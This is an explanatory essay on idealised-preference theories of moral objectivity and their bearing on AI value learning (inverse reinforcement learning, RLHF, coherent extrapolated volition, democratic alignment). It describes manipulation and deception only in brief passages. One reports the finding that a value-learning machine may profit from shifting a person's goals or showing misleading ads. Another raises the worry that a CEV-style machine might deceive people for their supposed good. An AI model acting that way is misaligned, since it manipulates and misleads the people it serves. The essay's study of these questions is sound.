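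Ana can be mistaken in the same ways. She might discover that her horror of slaughterhouses is mostly a horror of blood, which she would lose after a month of nursing. An argument between her and Ben can therefore be a joint enquiry, in which each helps the other work out what they would want on reflection. They are looking for the same answer only if their idealised preferences would agree, but they can help each other even if those preferences would differ.

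### An observer, a population and an adviser

In 1952, Roderick Firth proposed that an act is wrong if any ideal observer would react to it with a certain kind of disapproval. An ideal observer is a hypothetical person rather than a particular individual. He knows all the non-moral facts and can imagine them vividly, including how everyone affected feels. He has no personal stake in the matter and no special attachment to anyone involved. He is also consistent and otherwise a normal human being.

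Firth drew these traits from how people already criticise one another's moral judgements. We discount the opinion of a judge who doesn't know the facts or whose brother is on trial. Ben falls short of the ideal because he likes bacon and has never imagined a sow's life, and Ana may fall short because she is unusually fond of pigs. *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty* (2004) groups ideal observer theories with divine command theories because both define morality by how certain individuals respond, but Firth's theory does not require any ideal observer to exist.

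Richard Brandt doubted in 1955 that all ideal observers would react alike. He thought two people could fit Firth's description of an ideal observer and still react differently because of their upbringing. He had recently concluded from his interviews with the Hopi that whole groups could differ in this way about animals.

David Lewis argued in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989) that to value something is to desire to desire it. A heroin addict who craves the drug but wishes he didn't desires it without valuing it. On Lewis's account, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, meaning the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. To find out whether sparing pigs is a value, Ben should imagine as fully as he can what it would be like, for him and for the pigs, and see whether he wants to want it. Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and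 Idealization* that this takes accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every truth.

Lewis used "we" to mean, roughly, the speaker and people with similar dispositions, and he left open whether that includes everyone. He suspected that Mackie was right that, strictly speaking, there are no values, because they would have to meet a condition that nothing can meet. But he thought that whatever we would value under ideal conditions comes close enough to be called a value in a looser sense.

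Michael Smith took a firmer position on this question. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates well, which for Smith includes revising her desires until they form a more coherent and unified set.

The fully rational self acts as an adviser, and may advise a person to do something it would not do itself. In a case Smith took from Gary Watson, a man has just lost a game of squash and is so angry that he would hit his opponent with his racket if he went over to shake hands. His fully rational self would be calm and could safely shake hands, but would want the angry man to leave the court.

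Smith thought that questions about what there is reason to do have the same answer for everyone. Moral claims therefore presuppose that all fully rational people would want the same thing done in the same circumstances. Two brothers who each want the last pork chop for himself have similar desires, but they don't want the same thing done. Smith was optimistic that fully rational people's desires would converge, because argument had already helped produce agreement on questions that once bitterly divided people, such as slavery. He accepted that if their desires would not converge, there would be no moral facts.

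| | Whose responses count | How they are idealised | What follows if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firth | Any ideal observer's | Factual knowledge, vivid imagination, impartiality, consistency | An act that only some would condemn is not wrong |
| Lewis | The speaker's and those of people like her | Full imaginative acquaintance | Different groups may have different values |
| Smith | Every fully rational person's | True beliefs, good deliberation, coherent desires | There are no moral facts |

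### A fixed meaning for "right"

Yudkowsky, who argued that no argument would persuade every possible mind, offers another account in *The Meaning of Right* (2008). He thinks the speaker's values determine which standard "right" refers to, and that this standard stays the same even if we imagine those values changing.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with the word "sexy". It can describe a relation between a thing and a person, so that what counts as sexy depends on whose tastes we have in mind. It can also refer to one particular taste, regardless of who has it. He treats "right" in this second way. When Ana asks whether an act is right, she is applying a single, very complicated test that covers whether anyone died, whether people are happy and control their own lives, whether justice was done, and much else. The test also includes the arguments that would sway her if she heard them. Nobody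 could write it out in full, so Ana can easily be wrong about what it implies.

Suppose someone slips Ana a pill that makes her want to kill people. According to simple subjectivism, it would then be right for her to kill. Yudkowsky thinks it would still be wrong, because when we describe the case, we use "right" to mean our current standard. Contextualists use the same defence when they say that eating meat would still be wrong even if she had grown up approving of it.

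Yudkowsky compares rightness to a remainder in arithmetic. If you divide 17 apples into groups of five, two are left over. That remainder is a fact about the apples, though not an extra physical property like electric charge, and someone who says it is 3 has made a mistake. He thinks we can likewise work out whether an act is right by applying a standard to it. The standard exists in human minds, but we can still be wrong about its results.

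His view is subjectivist about how the word "right" gets its meaning, but not about what makes an act right. If Ana pulls a child off a railway track, her act is right because the child lives, not because she wants the child to live. But if a mind wanted only to make as many paperclips as possible, its word for what it ought to do would refer to a different standard. By that standard, it might truly say that it ought to turn a city into paperclips. It would not be contradicting Ana, so the problem of lost disagreement returns.

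Yudkowsky accepts that moral arguments would not move such a mind. He is more hopeful about humans, because they share much of their psychology. When two people argue about what is right, he thinks they may be comparing their best guesses at what they would believe if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think. He has also proposed a goal for AI along these lines, called "coherent extrapolated volition". But he does not think every dissenter changes the standard. If three people find a pie, a fair share is still a third each, even if one of them is a psychopath who demands all of it.

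Whether Yudkowsky's view makes morality relative among human beings therefore depends on how similar their values would be after reflection. The view also implies that speakers cannot be wrong about whether their deepest values are the right ones, because those values determine what they mean by "right". Ana could still be wrong about what her deepest values are.

### A watch and an ice-cream test

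Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, challenges subjectivists to explain why idealised responses should matter more than actual ones. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check that your watch has a good battery, because the time does not depend on your watch. But if the time were whatever your watch showed, the watch could never be slow, and a new battery would not make it more accurate. Similarly, if the pigs' suffering matters regardless of what Ben thinks, he has good reason to inform himself before he trusts his reaction. If his reaction determines whether it matters, it is harder to see why he should inform himself first.

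Subjectivists might answer that idealised preferences give more plausible results. Enoch thinks this isn't enough, because anyone could design any number of theories to give the results they want. Lewis pointed out that people already try to imagine an option fully before they decide how good it is. Enoch replies that they do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent truth about its value. He concedes that his argument does not refute subjectivists who propose to revise our ordinary thinking about value, and Sobel notes that many leading subjectivists have proposed such revisions.

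Sobel also offers a direct answer, which he develops for theories of what is good for a person and thinks extends to theories of reasons. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the experimenter has her cleanse her palate between flavours, makes sure she is equally hungry each time, and varies the order. These precautions are meant to ensure that she is reacting to the ice cream and not to something else, such as the taste of toothpaste. The experimenter can take them without knowing which flavour she ought to prefer.

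Sobel thinks the information that matters in subjectivism is about what the options are like, not about their value. If Ben is happy to eat factory-farmed pork because he pictures pigs rooting about in a field, then in a sense he approves of something he has imagined rather than the pork on his plate. Accurate information would make his preference a response to what he is actually eating.

Enoch also claims that subjectivists should start with actual desires, because the appeal of their view is that what is good for a person can't be alien to her. Sobel answers that people don't usually feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. Someone who would love butter pecan ice cream has a connection with it even if she has never tried it, which is why it makes sense for a parent to say, "Try it, you might like it." Enoch remained unconvinced and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off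 the Hook*.

Sobel has a good answer to the comparison with the watch, but it justifies less than a moral theory needs. It explains why Ben should know how pigs live, but not why he should be impartial, as Firth requires, or make his desires more unified, as Smith requires. Ben could know exactly what a sow goes through and still want the bacon without being misinformed about it. A subjectivist needs another reason to require impartiality. For example, Ben himself might want to be fair, or judging something *morally* might mean setting one's own interests aside.

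### The same facts in a different order

Subjectivists also assume that there is something in particular that Ben would want if he were better informed. But what he would want may depend on how he became informed.

Suppose we could measure Ben's concern for pigs on a scale from 0 to 10. It is now 4, and he will condemn factory farming only if it rises above 5. He is about to have two experiences. He will spend a week with a sow who knows her name and can open gates, which will raise his concern by 2. He will also work for a month in a shed full of crated sows. If his concern is above 5 when he arrives, the shed will horrify him and his concern will rise by 2. If it is 5 or lower, he will get used to the noise and his concern will halve.

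| Order | At the start | After one experience | After both | Does he condemn factory farming? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sow, then shed | 4 | 6 | 8 | Yes |
| Shed, then sow | 4 | 2 | 4 | No |

In both cases, Ben ends up knowing the same facts about pigs and makes no logical mistake. He could learn that visiting the sow and the shed in the other order would have led him to the opposite view, and he still might not change his mind.

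The numbers are invented, but order does affect real moral judgements. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that professional philosophers judged moral dilemmas differently depending on the order they read them in. In 2015 they found that encouraging philosophers to reflect first did not reduce the effect. These experiments were short, so the effect might disappear after years of thought.

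Ana may say that the shed hardened Ben and so distorted his judgement. Ben can reply that surgeons get used to blood, and nobody thinks this makes them worse judges of surgery. In the ice-cream test, a sip of water washes away the taste of toothpaste, but there is no obvious way to remove the shed's effect on Ben without also making him forget what he learned there.

In some cases, a person couldn't have all the relevant experiences in any order. Sobel gives the example of someone who wants to know exactly what each of her possible first kisses would be like. Once she has experienced a few, she can no longer experience one as a person who has never been kissed. If some experiences make others impossible, nobody could fully understand every option.

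One reply is that some moral questions have no definite answer. An act is wrong by Ben's standard if he would condemn it after every reasonable idealisation, and not wrong if he would condemn it after none. If he would condemn it after some but not others, there may be no fact of the matter. Many people treat vague words like "bald" this way. Some men are clearly bald and others clearly aren't, even though there are men in between. So it may be indeterminate whether factory farming is wrong by Ben's standard, even though burning a pig for fun certainly is.

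The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is sympathetic to subjectivism, thinks the problem is more fundamental. He has three worries about idealised values: indeterminacy, circularity and passivity.

Carlsmith's worry about indeterminacy concerns both the order of learning and what "full information" would involve. He might need a brain the size of a galaxy to possess it. He imagines meeting a version of himself with such a brain, who wants to fill the world with intricate machines computing something the present Carlsmith can't understand. The present Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies, but the enlarged Carlsmith says this would be a terrible mistake. The enlarged Carlsmith may have discovered something wonderful, or he may have gone mad by his former standards, and it is not clear that there is a fact of the matter.

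The circularity worry is about which of Ana's attitudes should decide how to idealise her. Suppose a novel contains no false claims but turns most of its readers into egoists. Should Ana's idealised self have read it? If her present attitudes decide, she can't be mistaken about how to idealise herself, although she might have chosen differently if she had known more. If her idealised attitudes decide, the account is circular, because we have to know how to idealise her before we can know what those attitudes are. The idealised Ana's approval of the process that produced her doesn't help, because a brainwashed Ana might also approve of brainwashing.

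By passivity, Carlsmith means treating one's values as already settled, so that one only has to discover them. Suppose Ana has full information and asks what she should do about meat. Under the theory, she should do whatever she would choose with full information. She already has it, so she has nothing left to look up and must choose. Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values by making such choices. He suggests treating our possible idealised selves as advisers whom we may ignore. If Ben learned that long reflection would make him cruel, he could take this as a reason to distrust that kind of reflection.

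People can still make ordinary mistakes about facts and consistency if Carlsmith's worries are right. But Ana may want to tell Ben, "You would agree with me if you knew what I know." Even if this is true, it gives Ben a reason to change his mind only if he trusts the person he would become by learning it. He usually will if he only needs to learn how sows live, but he may not if he would need a vastly larger brain.

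### Agreement, partial agreement and division

Suppose all idealised people would condemn factory farming, whatever their starting point and the order they learned things in. Ben would then be mistaken by his own idealised standard as well as by Ana's. He and Ana would have a common question to investigate, and Carlsmith's worries would matter less, since every reasonable procedure would give the same answer.

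Agreement among idealised people would not prove that objectivism is true. Nearly all humans find the smell of rotting flesh disgusting, but vultures do not. Humans agree because they are biologically similar, not because the smell is disgusting in itself. Objectivists and subjectivists could both accept that idealised people would condemn factory farming. The objectivist would say they condemn it because it is wrong, and the subjectivist would say it is wrong because they condemn it.

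The agreement would probably have limits. If a coherent Caligula is possible, someone could be informed and consistent without opposing torture, so Smith would have to show that Caligula is not fully rational. Lewis and Yudkowsky can exclude him because their theories do not require everyone to agree.

Idealised people might also agree about some questions and not others. They might all condemn narrow crates but disagree about whether it is wrong to painlessly kill a pig that has lived well. Ana could then show that Ben was mistaken about crates. They could still argue over facts and consistency in the case of painless killing, but at some point they would have to compromise or keep to their own positions.

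Suppose that idealised people would split into two groups over factory farming itself, and no further information or reflection would bring them to agree. According to Firth's definition, factory farming would not be wrong, as Ben believes, because some ideal observers would not disapprove of it. According to Smith, there would be no moral fact about it, which is what error theorists think about all moral questions. According to Lewis's looser account, each group would have its own values, as relativists believe. On Yudkowsky's view, the two groups would mean different things by "right".

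Even then, Ana and Ben might have something to argue about, because they would not know which groups they belonged to. Ben might turn out to be in the group that condemns factory farming. So the possibility of a split is a poor reason for people to stop arguing before they have much evidence that they are on opposite sides of it.

We can't observe idealised people, so the evidence has to come from real people as they become better informed and more reflective. Smith's appeal to history is one example. The agreement that slavery is wrong counts in favour of convergence, but it has causes besides argument. It took a war to end slavery in the United States, and most people since have grown up being told it was wrong.

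Experiments can separate the effects of argument from those of power and upbringing. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,143 university students to a class on either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the students in the meat class agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of those in the charity class. Receipts from campus restaurants showed that students in the meat class bought meat less often afterwards.

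This suggests that some disagreement about meat depends on what people have read and thought about. But most of the students who had studied the subject still did not agree that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical. The article they read also argued for vegetarianism, so the result does not show what they would believe after hearing both sides.

A better test of convergence would take people who disagreed, give them the same facts and the best arguments on each side in varying orders, and follow them for several years. If their views moved closer together regardless of the order, that would be evidence for convergence. If they settled into stable groups according to their upbringing or what they had learned first, that would be evidence against it. The researchers would also have to check that people weren't agreeing just to get along. Neither result would be conclusive, since the participants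 would still be far from fully informed.

### What idealisation makes objective

Idealisation most clearly makes morality objective in the sense that people can be mistaken about it. Ana, Ben and even everyone in their society can be wrong about what they would want on reflection. This holds even if some questions have no determinate answer, because others do.

Whether idealisation also makes moral claims true for everyone depends on whether idealised people would come to share the same values. Firth can avoid relativism without this convergence, but only by saying that an act is not wrong if some ideal observers wouldn't disapprove of it. For Lewis and Yudkowsky, moral truth is the same for everyone only to the extent that people are alike.

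Idealised values do not depend on what anyone currently thinks, so factory farming could be wrong even if everyone approved of it. But they still depend on what people would think after informed reflection or, on Yudkowsky's view, on which values gave the word "right" its meaning. An objectivist like Enoch wants to say that pigs' suffering would matter even if no amount of reflection would lead anyone to care about it. A subjectivist can't say this if "anyone" includes her, although she can say that the suffering would matter even if reflection would never lead anybody else to care.

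Idealisation comes closest to providing categorical reasons if Smith is right about convergence. Ben would then have a reason to stop eating factory-farmed pork whatever he now wants or his society accepts, because every fully rational person would want him to stop. If Smith is wrong, Ben may have a reason to stop only if a better-informed Ben would care about the pigs, and Ana can't be sure he would.

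## Can a machine learn human values without an answer about objectivity?

Nobody can observe what Ben would value if he knew all the facts and had thought them through, so a designer who wants a machine to act on Ben's values has to estimate them from what he does and says now. Value learning means inferring from human behaviour or judgement what an AI system should aim at.

In one method, inverse reinforcement learning, a program takes a record of what people do and searches for a reward function that would explain their behaviour. A reward function is a rule that scores acts or outcomes. In another, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a chatbot. A program learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that the program scores highly.

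Suppose a developer asks 100 people to compare two dinner menus. Seventy share Ben's standard and choose the one with pork, and thirty share Ana's and choose the one with lentils. Kazeev and Phan (2026) say in *Position* that the standard method largely treats such disagreement as noise and averages it away. Averaging makes sense if the raters are all estimating one quantity, as when visitors to a fair guess a pig's weight. If they are applying different standards, the average may match no one's standard. And if pigs' suffering matters whatever anyone thinks, the majority is wrong, and a larger sample would repeat the mistake.

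The developer therefore has to decide whose judgements count, which of those judgements are mistaken, and what to do when people disagree. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) complain that designers usually let people train a system without asking whether the information those people provide is suitable.

### Yudkowsky's proposal of 2004

In an early proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) described an objective for a future AI that would leave much of this to the machine. The proposal depends on the difference between what people decide and what they want. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and chooses box A when the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows where the diamond is and hands Fred box A respects his decision but doesn't help him get what he wants.

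Yudkowsky wanted the machine to make the same correction for all of humanity. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the machine would predict what we would choose if we were better informed, thought more quickly, were closer to the people we would like to be, and "had grown up farther together". It would then look for the desires that converge.

It is as uncertain here as it was for Smith whether idealised people would agree. Where they would disagree, the formula gives the machine no common wish to carry out. Suppose they would all oppose narrow crates but would disagree about painless killing. The machine could act against the crates, but the designer would still need a rule for cases like killing, because leaving slaughterhouses alone is also a policy, and it is the one Ben prefers.

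Kazeev and Phan have a different objection to the proposal, which is that the machine would deceive people if it concluded that idealised people would approve of some well-meant deception. They want an AI system to be honest regardless of what anyone, idealised or not, would want.

### One choice read three ways

Fred's case assumes that he wants the diamond. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether a machine could learn what someone wants from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what he wants, and a planner, which turns what he wants into actions and contains all his biases and limitations. The machine observes only the actions.

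Suppose Ben takes bacon instead of lentils in a canteen. At least three descriptions fit.

| Description of Ben | Score for bacon | Score for lentils | How he chooses | What would serve him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with a goal | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher score | Bacon |
| Anti-rational, with the opposite goal | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower score | Lentils |
| No goal, with a fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Takes bacon whatever the scores | Neither more than the other |

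Watching Ben for longer doesn't help. Even if the machine knew what he would do in every possible situation, it could score those actions 1 and all others 0, and describe him as perfectly rational. It could also reverse the signs of the scores and describe him as always defeating his own aims. Or it could treat his behaviour as a long list of habits. All three descriptions predict everything he does, but they have completely different implications for how to help him.

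Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a machine with no assumptions about the planner cannot find a safe policy either. Whatever the machine does, Ben might have goals under which the result is far worse than the best available. The shortfall could be at least half as large as the largest shortfall that any policy could produce under any goals.

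When several explanations fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Any such program contains enough information to work out everything Ben does. Given that information, each of the three descriptions in the table takes only a little extra code, so all three are close to the shortest possible. Turning any description into its opposite takes two minus signs, one for the planner and one for the reward function.

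The description most people would find sensible says what Ben wants and what mistakes he makes in pursuing it, and it is probably longer than the odd ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of Ben would have to record how strongly each such influence affects him. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the odd descriptions are short, given a reasonable programming language, but they only conjecture that the sensible one is longer. Their conclusion doesn't depend on this conjecture, because a preference for simplicity already gives no way to choose between a sensible description and its opposite.

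### What counts as Ben's mistake

People judge one another's aims and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and that designers must give machines similar ones. They call these "normative assumptions" and compare the need for them to Hume's claim that no statement of fact entails an "ought".

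Their poker example shows how much depends on such assumptions. Alice calls with a strong hand that Bob can beat only if he holds two particular cards, and Bob has been playing very confidently. She may want to win his money and have calculated that he is unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. If Alice were a computer program, a researcher could look at her code to see which calculation she made, but only if he already knew what its variables stood for. He could also watch her play other hands, but he would still have to assume something about how her choices reflect her aims.

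A designer can make two kinds of assumption about Ben. She may assume that he makes a mistake when he orders pork from a farm he wrongly believes to be humane. This assumption is about how his choice relates to what he wants, and psychologists can help her with it. She may also assume that he is wrong not to care about pigs. That is a moral claim, and no study of how he plans will support it unless his own idealised preferences settle the matter. The mathematical result is compatible with both objectivism and subjectivism, since there could be facts about Ben's values that his behaviour does not reveal.

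Even assumptions of the first kind raise the question of whose judgement to use. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study they also cite, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

A machine that can influence Ben also needs a way to tell argument from manipulation. If it shows him misleading advertisements and then counts his purchases as evidence of what he likes, it will infer that it has served him well. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine may even gain, by its own calculations, from changing what he pursues. Suppose it assigns a small probability to the idea that whatever Ben pursues after the change is what he really values. If the new goal is very easy to satisfy and pursuing it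 barely interferes with his old goals, the expected gain can outweigh the loss. To avoid this, the designer has to say which changes to Ben count as overriding his values. Stevenson classed any effective statement of fact as a reason, and his critics asked him for a similar distinction.

### Attempts to supply the missing assumption

Many designers assume that people choose sensibly but with some random error. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the usual formula, known as Boltzmann rationality, for the probability of choosing an option *c*:

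P(*c*) ∝ exp(β E[*U*(*c*)])

Here E[*U*(*c*)] is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 0 he chooses at random, and as β grows he comes closer to always choosing the best option. If β is 1 and bacon is worth one unit more to Ben than lentils, he takes bacon about 73% of the time. Since β is never negative, this assumption excludes the anti-rational Ben.

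But people's errors are not all random. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) allows for how much attention people pay to the values of their options and for which option they pick by default. Applied to Ben's lunch, its formula is:

log-odds of bacon = attention × (value of bacon − value of lentils) + default

Choosing bacon 73% of the time corresponds to log-odds of about 1. If attention is 1 and there is no default, bacon is worth one unit more to him than lentils. But if the canteen puts bacon at the front of the counter, and this adds a default of 3, then lentils are worth two units more to him, because 1 × (−2) + 3 = 1. The designer cannot tell which explanation is right by collecting more records of the same choices or using a larger model. She would have to learn about the default in some other way, perhaps by moving the bacon to see whether his choices change.

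Other recent papers report the same difficulty. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that behaviour does not determine both people's beliefs and their goals without further restrictions. Ben may order pork because he doesn't care about pigs or because he thinks they live well. Researchers can infer beliefs more easily when they can treat the goal as known, as with a game player who presumably wants to win.

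According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), forcing a rational person to choose between options she cannot compare makes her look error-prone. If Ana cannot rank sparing her grandmother's feelings against refusing to eat her roast, she may eat it one Sunday and refuse it the next. A program that assumes she has a single ranking will treat one of those choices as a mistake.

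People are also still learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies someone whose choices improve with experience. An observer who assumes only that the learner's average regret approaches zero over time can in general learn the favourite option in each situation but nothing about how the others compare. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can estimate the whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often the learner visited each situation. But a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would already have to estimate the value of every act correctly, which people don't do.

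Researchers can instead collect behaviour from people whose goals they already know. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a program on pairs of behaviour and known reward functions to infer goals without a theory of how people err. It scored close to the maximum on an existing test with imperfect behaviour. It also inferred the goals of robot-arm tasks from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as those demonstrations allowed.

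This is progress on the problem of error, and it avoids the serious risk of assuming the wrong model of behaviour. Schwarzer and colleagues cite proofs that a wrong assumption about behaviour almost always produces a wrong reward function, and that in some settings a tiny error in the assumption can produce an enormous error in the reward function. But their program works only if the new behaviour is of the same kind as the behaviour it learned from, and somebody has to supply the correct goals. A researcher who sets a robot the task of moving a block knows what its goal is. To train a program on moral values in this way, she would need a group of people whose true values she already knew.

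### Aspirations, votes and revision

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong thing to learn. People form preferences from reasons and values, so a record of what Ben prefers omits why he prefers it, and his preferences change with the context. They propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate these norms. This negotiation would resemble the compromises Wong hopes for.

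Kazeev and Phan reply that if the parties hold bad values, the negotiation may endorse them. They would train AI to meet human *aspirations*, meaning what people want from an AI on reflection, rather than what they reward in the moment. For example, people say they want honest answers but often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Kazeev and Phan would require the system to aim at competence while remaining factually accurate, honest and lawful. It would adapt to different values and local preferences only where it could still meet these requirements.

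Kazeev and Phan respond to the charge that this floor is itself a product of Western culture by arguing that each part has an external test. Accuracy can be checked against reality, competence against outcomes, honesty against a system's own internal probabilities, and lawfulness against whether rules are applied predictably. Gender roles have no such test, so a designer could only add up opinions about them. Kazeev and Phan concede that committing to external tests is also a choice from within a tradition.

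The floor also leaves out much of morality. It is meant to keep AI from endorsing caste segregation, but a state could apply caste laws predictably and describe them honestly. Accuracy would count against any false beliefs used to defend the laws, but not against someone who valued hierarchy for its own sake. The dispute about pork would probably fall above the floor, where the system should present a range of reasonable views. Ana would say that including Ben's view in that range already treats it as reasonable.

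Other writers want the people whom an AI affects to decide how it should behave. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) explain how uncertainty about ethics and metaethics motivates this view. If a developer could show that eating meat was objectively wrong, she could justify building an assistant that refuses to buy it. She can't show this, because reasonable people disagree about meat and about whether there is any objective truth on the matter. A fair vote might justify her choice politically instead.

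Steingrüber and Baum doubt that the assistant's refusal would always need such a justification. If Ben can use another assistant or go to the butcher, the developer coerces him no more than a vegan supermarket does. If everyone has to shop through the same assistant, she may well be coercing him. They also point out that a vote needs rules, such as equal votes for all, and that these rules rest on moral assumptions that some voters may reject. Nor is it clear that people would agree on enough to guide the system. (Pigs, whom the decision affects most, would have no vote.)

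Experts might instead use a decision rule designed for moral uncertainty. The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord recommend weighting each moral view and choosing the act with the highest total weighted value. Suppose a designer gives Ana's standard a weight of 0.3 and Ben's 0.7. Buying the bacon has a value of −10 by Ana's standard and 1 by Ben's, and buying nothing has a value of 0 by both. The total for buying the bacon is 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 1 = −2.3, so the assistant should not buy it.

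This rule lets the designer act before she knows which view is right. But she would naturally treat the weights as probabilities that each view is correct, and a relativist who thinks both are correct for different people would have to explain what the weights measure. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts or votes alone may not be enough. They suggest combining the two and preventing any single AI system from becoming unavoidable.

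Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no fixed set of values is sufficient, whoever chooses it, because behaviour does not settle what people ought to value, important values have no common measure, and AI changes the world in which designers wrote their instructions. For example, a designer may tell an assistant to obtain users' consent and define consent as explicit approval. Years later, users may approve almost anything because they have become attached to the assistant, so their approval will no longer show the kind of consent the designer wanted. Spizzirri objects only to fixed instructions. He wants systems whose values continue to develop, and admits that it is unknown whether anyone can build them.

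The example of consent is a good reason to keep instructions open to revision. But a system can revise its values for the worse, and the designer needs a way to recognise this. Judging revisions by the system's own values, present or future, leads to the circularity Carlsmith found in idealised preferences. Spizzirri also takes from Isaiah Berlin the claim that values have no common measure, which philosophers dispute.

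In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) call for AI that supports human and ecological flourishing without imposing one idea of the good life. Some of them work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, though they do not speak for those companies. They deny that their view commits them to "naïve moral relativism", on which a system would satisfy any preference, appropriate or not. Users and communities would choose the goals a system helps them pursue. This protects Ben from Ana's developer but leaves open which of his preferences are inappropriate.

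### What successful prediction would show

Suppose a system learned to predict, almost without error, what Ben would say about any moral question after a year of study. It would be very useful to him, but its accuracy would not show that his answers were right. A system trained on slaveholders might predict their considered opinions equally well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the similar point that a reward function learned from preferences can produce a useful system without measuring anyone's welfare. A subjectivist who identifies moral truth with Ben's idealised preferences could still treat the predictions as evidence of what is wrong by Ben's standard, if a year of study idealises his preferences enough.

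Agreement among several AI systems may be weak evidence that their moral judgment is correct. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, which Steingrüber and Baum discuss, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows, if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and they judge independently. Three independent voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 65% of the time, and 101 of them about 98% of the time. But if 101 AI systems learned from the same texts and the same raters, they may all repeat one error, and their vote could be no more reliable than a single system's judgment. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, so the systems' agreement cannot establish that one exists.

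The systems' opinions may also depend on their makers' opinions. Lu (2026) argues in *Meta-ethics and AI* that the ethics of present AI systems reflects the principles of the people who design them. If developers trained a chatbot to condemn cruelty to animals, its condemnation of factory farming would be poor evidence that Ben should condemn it too.

The evidence would be better if separate teams trained systems on material from very different societies and the systems still predicted the same reflective judgements. The teams would also have to check those predictions against people's conclusions after real study. Such agreement would support Smith's hope that informed people converge, but shared human biology could explain it as well as objective moral truth could.

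If a system predicts that Ben would come to oppose factory farming, he still has reason to ask which facts or arguments would change his mind. He can then check the facts and look for mistakes in the arguments, as he would if Ana had offered them.
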